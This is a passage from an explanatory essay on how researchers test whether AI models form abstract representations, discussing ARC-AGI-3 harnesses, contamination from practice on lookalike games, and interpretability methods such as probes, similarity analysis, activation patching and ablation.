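It is also unclear how closely the concepts in the notes resemble people's. A person reading the word "hub" expects a solid object that stays the same when it turns. In the invented game, a player could note that "red slides until blocked", or that "the 2 in a row moves to the last 0 before another digit". Both rules correctly predict the result of every press while red is a single cell. Their predictions differ when a later level replaces that cell with a corner piece whose upper and lower rows meet different obstacles, because the second rule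 moves each row separately and splits the piece in two.

ARC-AGI-3 includes changes of this kind. Later levels introduce new layouts and objects and count more toward the score, so a model that finishes a game efficiently has usually passed several tests of its rule. This is better evidence of an abstract rule than one correct ARC grid. But the designers chose all the changes, and ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A rule that held through every level could still fail after a change the designers didn't think of.

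Another way to probe the notes would be to rebuild the games without the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark about discovering the rules of games, rebuilt five of the public games using short strings of text to find out how much of the difficulty comes from vision and spatial reasoning. The text versions aren't exact copies, because some of the games' logic is inherently spatial. A model that did equally well on both versions might be using the same non-spatial description for each, but the mismatch between versions would make a difference in score hard to interpret.

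### Practice on similar games

Efficient play is evidence of a predictive model only when the game is new to the player. ARC Prize showed this with a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human players' moves. Like Block's conversation machine, the harness retrieves stored responses without working anything out.

The quoted note comes from s5i5, one of the public games. By the time Astra came out, people had been able to play it online for about five months, and ARC Prize had published recordings of human players. The note may still be Astra's own work, but it is a weaker example than a note from a game nobody outside ARC Prize had seen. The main scores don't have this problem because they come from the 55 games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. A small risk of leaks remains, since ARC Prize has to send those games to the companies' servers.

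Training on similar games is harder to rule out. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate large numbers of lookalike games and train models on them. It suggests that something similar happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, by accident or on purpose. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched the digits 3 and 6 to green and magenta. This is the colour code ARC uses, but the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark.

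The evidence that developers have trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3 is more circumstantial. The best score rose from below 1% to almost 100% in less than six months, as one would expect if such training had begun, but general progress and the change of harness could also explain much of the rise. The change of harness alone raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points.

A better check would use private games of a different kind. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* shows one way to prevent preparation. Players must find the best next move in 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI doesn't disclose which game it is. But players don't have to discover the rules by acting, so a good score would be weak evidence of the ability that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

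If Astra did practise on lookalike games, it could have learned what to try first and what a goal usually looks like, which would make the comparison with first-time human players less fair. Many of those people had presumably played video games before, but not thousands of games in this exact format. Practice wouldn't have taught Astra how a particular unseen game works. It would still have had to learn that within a few dozen moves, so its efficient play would still be evidence that it formed a predictive model of that game.

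### Whose model of the game is it?

Astra loses more than a third of its score with the Standard harness, although the network is the same. That makes it harder to say what "the model" represents. Some harnesses clearly contain knowledge that comes from people, so a good score can partly reflect those people's understanding of the game. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that strategies engineered for known games don't carry over to new ones.

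Other harnesses give the model a workspace. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that discovers how unknown games work by writing programs for them. Each program is a representation that anyone can read, run and compare with the game. The network writes the program, but the program is stored in a file outside the network.

The Provider Adapter is closer to this second kind. It supplies no strategy or facts about the games, and what it preserves comes from the model's own reasoning and play. Crediting Astra with the result seems as reasonable as crediting a mathematician with a proof she worked out on paper, but the credit belongs to Astra together with its memory. The 99.9% score doesn't show that the network could rebuild the same picture of a game from one screen and a short note, and the lower Standard scores suggest that it often couldn't.

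The adapter also makes the model's picture of the game harder to examine. ARC Prize describes the reasoning that the adapter preserves as opaque, so testers can pass it back to the model but can't read it. The highest scores thus come from the condition in which testers can read the least of the model's account of the game. Astra's representation of the hub in s5i5 could be in a written note, in the preserved reasoning, or in activity that the network computes afresh each time it reads the screen, so anyone studying it has to decide where to look first.

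## What can be learned by looking inside the model?

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of steps called layers. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can record these numbers, which are the model's internal activity, or change some of them partway through and see how the answer is affected. Psychologists who argued about mental images could do neither, so they were left with competing theories that fitted the same behaviour.

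A representation has to carry information that the model uses in later processing. Probes test whether the information is there, and causal interventions test whether the model uses it.

### Reading information with a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict some property of the input. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) credits the method to Alain and Bengio, who in 2016 trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network and left the network itself unchanged. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activity and turns it into a probability:

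```
h    = the model's internal activity for one puzzle
w, b = weights and a constant that the researchers fit

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))
```

Researchers fit the weights of a weighted sum on some puzzles and test them on others. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form that such a sum can extract.

A probe with thousands of weights may also achieve high accuracy because it has learned the task itself. Researchers can check this with a control task, in which they give each type of input a random label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe gets 97% on the real property and 94% on the random labels, the 97% is weak evidence that the model represents the property. Scores of 95% and 60% would be much better evidence.

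Even a perfect probe can find information that the model ignores. Imagine a tiny network for the sliding puzzle whose internal activity consists of just two numbers:

```
h1 = the smallest gap between a red cell and the blue cells
h2 = 1 if the red cells form a single piece, otherwise 0

places to move every red cell = 1 × h1 + 0 × h2
```

| Test grid | h1 | h2 | Network's move | Right move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
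| Corner piece, two places away | 2 | 1 | 2 places | 2 places |
| Two bars, one and three places away | 1 | 0 | 1 place for both | 1 place and 3 places |

The network uses the least-gap rule, and its output doesn't depend on whether the red cells belong together. Changing h1 from 2 to 1 makes the network move the piece one place instead of two, while changing h2 from 1 to 0 has no effect on the move. A researcher who used only a probe might conclude that the network represents the corner piece as an object, because a probe that outputs "single piece" whenever h2 is above 0.5 is always right.

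Real models also fail to use information that a probe can read. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on pictures in which a line segment points to one of several numbered dots. A linear probe on the vision encoder, the part that converts the picture into numbers for the language model, recovered the line's angle with an average error of about 2°. The probe was off by 0.71 dots, while the model's own answers were off by 4.22 or 5.60 dots, depending on the question. The mistake therefore probably arises after the encoder.

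Probes can also suggest that information is missing. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), three vision-language models compared two views of an object. Probes of the models' activity just before the answer detected perfectly whether the object had been rotated. For the exact angle, the probes scored only 13 to 16 out of 100 after adjusting for guessing. The models' own answers were within 1.4 points of the probes' scores, so using the available information better would have helped them little.

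How much a probe reveals also depends on the property it reads. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), Yang, Jian and colleagues gave models a written account of a person turning on the spot and noting what they see after each turn. The model had to name what the person would see after the last turn. Probes read the direction and angle of each turn with more than 99% accuracy in most layers, but the text states both, so this reveals little about reasoning. Probes were much less accurate at recovering the person's final orientation, which the model has to work out.

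### Comparing patterns of similarity

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems group the same stimuli. For each system, researchers calculate how different its activity is for every pair of stimuli, then check whether the two sets of differences match:

```
D(i, j) = 1 − correlation(activity for stimulus i, activity for stimulus j)

similarity of two systems = correlation between their D values
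                            over all pairs of stimuli
```

Researchers can study what a system encodes by comparing its activity for different objects. If the objects are a red corner piece, a green corner piece and a red bar, a system that mainly encodes shape will have similar activity for the two corner pieces, and one that mainly encodes colour will have similar activity for the two red objects. Researchers can use this method to compare a network with a brain because they don't have to match individual parts of one with parts of the other. The method can support the claim that two systems organise the stimuli in similar ways.

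A related method shows how a single model organises puzzles. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts. They labelled each puzzle by its concept, its layout (what is in the grid), its selector (which objects the rule affects) and its action (what happens to them). They then measured how often two puzzles with the same label produced more similar activity in the model than two with different labels, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

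| Shared label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Qwen3.5-27B is an open-weight reasoning model, and VARC is an 18-million-parameter network that the researchers trained only on these puzzles. Both group puzzles mainly by action, such as recolouring or moving, even when the scenes and rules differ. Visual similarity between the grids explains only part of this grouping. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, Qwen's score for grouping by action fell only to 71.6%, compared with 60% for a measure based on visual features alone.

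This is evidence of abstraction, because "recolour" applies to any objects in any grid. The selector, which often contains concepts such as "inside" or "above", influences the grouping much less.

VARC groups the puzzles by action more clearly than Qwen does, but it solved only 17.6% of the test grids, compared with Qwen's 63.5%, so clear grouping doesn't guarantee good solutions. Mondorf and colleagues also recorded Qwen's activity right after the last demonstration, before it had written any reasoning. They call the link between these groupings and the models' behaviour correlational, and suggest altering the models' activity to test it.

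*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) reports another gap between models' internal activity and their answers. When vision-language models had to predict how text in a picture would look after rotation, their internal state moved partway towards the state produced by seeing the rotated text, but their answers still tended to repeat the original text.

### Changing the activity

The most common causal test is activation patching. As *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) explains, researchers run a model on a problem it solves and on an altered version it fails, then copy part of the model's internal activity from the first run into the second. If the model then gives the right answer, the copied activity carries information needed to solve the problem.

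Researchers can also copy activity between two problems that the model solves and predict which new answer should result. They measure the effect with logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

```
y  = the model's original answer
y* = the answer the researchers predict after copying

effect = (logit of y* − logit of y) after copying
       − (logit of y* − logit of y) before copying
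```

Suppose the original answer has a logit of 7 and the predicted answer has a logit of 2, and copying changes these to 3 and 6. The predicted answer's logit minus the original's rises from −5 to 3, so the effect is 3 − (−5) = 8, and the predicted answer now has the higher logit.

Patching can mislead if the copied activity doesn't fit its new surroundings, or if another part of the model does the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends combining patching with ablation (switching off parts of the model), control patches of unrelated activity, and tests on new kinds of examples.

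### Roles that work for any word

Yang, Campbell and colleagues, in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), studied how Meta's Llama3-70B completes patterns of words. The words were random, so knowing which words usually go together was no help. In an ABA pattern the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. Given two complete examples, Llama finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

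To find out whether the model represents the roles A and B separately from the words, the researchers built pairs of problems like this one, shortened here to one complete example:

```
Original (ABA):   dog cup dog    pen hat ?    →  pen
Source (ABB):     cup dog dog    hat pen ?    →  pen
```

In both problems, the complete example ends in "dog" and the right answer is "pen". But "dog" has role A in the original and role B in the source. If activity copied from the source into the original carries only words, the model should still answer "pen". If it carries the role, the model should switch to the ABB pattern and favour "hat".

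Copying the output of certain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, made the model more likely to produce "hat". Heads in early layers marked the third word's role according to which earlier word it matched, and heads in middle layers predicted which role should come next. A similar test, which changed only the words, identified heads in later layers that retrieved the word with the predicted role.

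Ablation supported the same conclusion. The probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero when the researchers switched off the heads with the largest effects. To get the same drop by switching off the least important heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them.

This is strong evidence that Llama solves these problems with an abstract rule, because the roles it uses apply to any word. The abstraction isn't perfect, since the heads that handle roles also carry some information about the particular words. The patching results come from a small sample of problems that Llama had answered correctly, so they don't explain its mistakes. A rule about repeated words is also much simpler than most ARC rules.

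Li and Webb, in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns to find out when such roles develop. Their intervention changes only the activity at the third word of the complete example:

```
new activity = old activity − average activity for ABA
                            + average activity for ABB
```

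The flip rate is the share of problems in which the network then gives the answer that the other rule would require. They measured it when each network first reached 95% accuracy:

| Words in the vocabulary | Rules in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 100 | 10 | 95% |
| 500 or more | 2 | close to 100% |

All of these networks were about equally accurate, but only some used roles that the intervention could swap. The others apparently relied on statistics about particular words. With further training, the flip rate of the networks with small vocabularies rose long after their accuracy had levelled off. A network can therefore change how it solves a task while its score stays almost the same.

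In another experiment, Li and Webb trained some networks on words that always had the same role. These networks solved almost all new problems of that kind. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed, and the intervention flipped almost none of their answers to the reversed problems. Networks trained without fixed roles solved such problems, and the intervention flipped 98% of their answers. The behavioural and internal tests agree, so together they are more convincing than either alone.

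The researchers also found a good way to determine more specifically what a probe detects. In an ABA problem, the word with role A is also the right answer, so a probe trained on ABA problems could be detecting either. In an ABB problem, they are different words. The researchers tested each probe on the rule it hadn't been trained on and found that the first five layers carry the role, while the last five carry the answer.

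A high flip rate does not fully establish how a model solves the task. A network without any attention heads also reached 100%, and how it implements the roles is unknown. The small language models applied the rule to new words by a different method from Llama's.

### Keeping colours and shapes together

In a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a solver has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Assouel, Campbell and Webb found in *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) that the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B does this by first locating an object, then using its position to retrieve its colour and shape. The position works like a label because it is independent of the object's appearance. Pylyshyn, who rejected the idea that the mind contains pictures, had proposed that human vision also keeps track of objects with such labels.

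To test this, the researchers showed the model four objects and asked for the colour of one. They then swapped the position labels of that object and another inside the model. Swapping them in the later layers, where the model retrieves colours, made it give the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair. The same swap in earlier layers had far less effect.

They also used the labels to repair mistakes. The model had to name the one object that a caption left out. This was harder when objects shared colours and shapes, and the position labels were weaker in those pictures. The researchers replaced the weak label with an average one from pictures whose objects were easy to tell apart:

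| Objects in the picture | Easy to tell apart | Shared colours and shapes | Shared, with the label replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Almost any damage to a model can make it fail, so an intervention that corrects mistakes is better evidence that the researchers have found something the model depends on.

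Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a model treats the red corner piece as an object, because each shape covered several of the patches the model divides a picture into. But the shapes were all the same size and sat in separate places on a regular array. An ARC solver also has to group cells into irregular pieces, some of which touch.

A failure to connect two pieces of information may also explain the errors in the viewpoint task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 49% of those questions correctly, and a few attention heads in its last eight layers mostly determined its answers. Yang, Jian and colleagues conclude that these heads fail to connect the direction the person is facing with the object seen in that direction. Retraining only 32 heads raised accuracy to 79%. But the probes had recovered the person's orientation imperfectly, so in some cases the heads may have lacked accurate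 information about it.

### The same picture from different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, so no further test of outputs could distinguish the two networks.

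The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. The second had the same design but started with random weights, and the researchers used gradient descent, the standard way to train AI models, to make it copy the skull.

Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, the left and right halves of these pictures match from an early layer onwards, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network builds the skull from irregular patterns that become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the trained network it distorts the whole image.

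Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a "fractured entangled representation". It stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, which interfere with unrelated features. They argue that this could make large models worse at generalising, being creative and learning new things.

The skulls show that even a complete record of right answers doesn't reveal how a network organises what it has learned. They are weaker evidence about large models, because each network had to produce only one picture, and Li and Webb found that varied training data encouraged networks to develop general roles. In one example from language models, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and the researchers acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in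 newer models.

### Strong signals can hide important ones

Researchers who look inside a model may notice only its most prominent features. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, in *Representation biases* (2025), describe a network trained to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about the same input, one depending on a simple feature and the other on a complicated one. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the answers, the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variation in activity and the complicated one for only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that features also account for more of the variation if the network learns them earlier or if they appear more often in its training data.

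This can badly mislead a similarity analysis. The network that answered both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the simple question and very different from one trained only on the complicated question. In another comparison, networks trained on several complicated questions looked less like one another than like networks trained on simple questions.

In a puzzle model, colour might be the simple feature and containment the complicated one. Two models could then seem to represent puzzles the same way because both encode colour strongly, even if only one uses containment. For the same reason, Qwen3.5-27B could still be using "inside" to solve puzzles despite its weak grouping by selector.

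Interventions solve only part of this problem, because researchers usually choose what to alter by first looking for strong signals. A large intervention can also mask the effect of a second mechanism that normally contributes to the answer.

In an extreme case, a system might use information throughout a calculation that a simple probe couldn't find at any step. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Lampinen and colleagues note that this is too slow for many practical uses. Trained networks are therefore unlikely to work this way, but the example shows that a failed probe can't prove that information is absent.

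### Does the model's activity resemble a brain's?

A close match between a model's activity and human brain activity is weak evidence that the model solves puzzles as people do, because very different models can have high similarity scores. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, in *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. Several of the best-matching models were practically tied, although they differed in design, training data and training task. The best models' activity predicted a person's scans at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

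The researchers then applied a stricter test, checking whether each model reproduced how closely each visual region of the brain resembles the others. This profile is much the same from person to person. No model reproduced it as well as another human brain did, and models that had tied on the usual measure now differed sharply. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without working like a brain. Their participants only watched videos, so the study doesn't show whether any model resembles people searching for an abstract rule.

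### Closed models and long reasoning

Researchers can use these methods only on models whose internal activity they can access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders see only the answers and sometimes part of the reasoning. Yang, Jian and colleagues included Google's Gemini 3 Flash in their viewpoint test but could report only its accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues chose open-weight models so that others could reproduce their results. The most accurate of these models, Qwen3.5-27B, solved all ten test grids in only 23% of the puzzles.

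The best internal evidence therefore comes from models weaker than those that reached human-level scores. The stronger models may have developed more abstract representations or found more unintended rules that happen to work. The companies that built them could run the experiments themselves or give outside researchers access.

Long reasoning is hard to study even when a model's weights are public. The studies of Llama3-70B and Qwen2-VL-7B examined short answers that the models gave immediately. A reasoning model may solve an ARC puzzle partly in the text it writes, so researchers would have to alter that text as well as the model's internal activity.

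### Combining behaviour and internal evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an open-weight model represents the pieces in the sliding puzzle as objects. The researcher would first check that the model solves the grids on which the line-by-line, lower-digit and least-gap rules fail. Guided by a cognitive model in which people move whole pieces, they would then train a probe to detect which red cells belong together. They would test the probe on new shapes and colours and include a control task.

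They could then edit the activity so that one cell of the far bar belongs to the near bar. A method described in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes such edits more precise by changing only the part of the activity that a probe reads. If the model moves cells according to the object they belong to, the edit should produce a very particular mistake:

```
Test grid         Right answer      After the edit
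🟦⬛🟥⬛⬛        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛
🟦⬛🟥⬛⬛        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛
🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛        🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛        🟦⬛⬛⬛⬛
🟦⬛⬛⬛🟥        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛
🟦⬛⬛⬛🟥        🟦🟥⬛⬛⬛        🟦⬛⬛🟥⬛
```

The bottom red cell moves one place, like the near bar, instead of three. A model that works line by line doesn't use information about which cells belong together, so the edit shouldn't affect its answer. If the predicted mistake appeared across many shapes and colours, and random edits of the same size didn't cause it, that would be good evidence that the model represents objects and uses those representations to solve these puzzles.

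The model might use a different method on other puzzles, so the researcher would need to repeat the test on a broad sample before explaining a whole benchmark score this way. Nobody can make such a precise edit in a person's brain, so to show that people and the model use the same kind of representation, the researcher would have to compare their errors and check whether the same changes to a puzzle make it harder for both.
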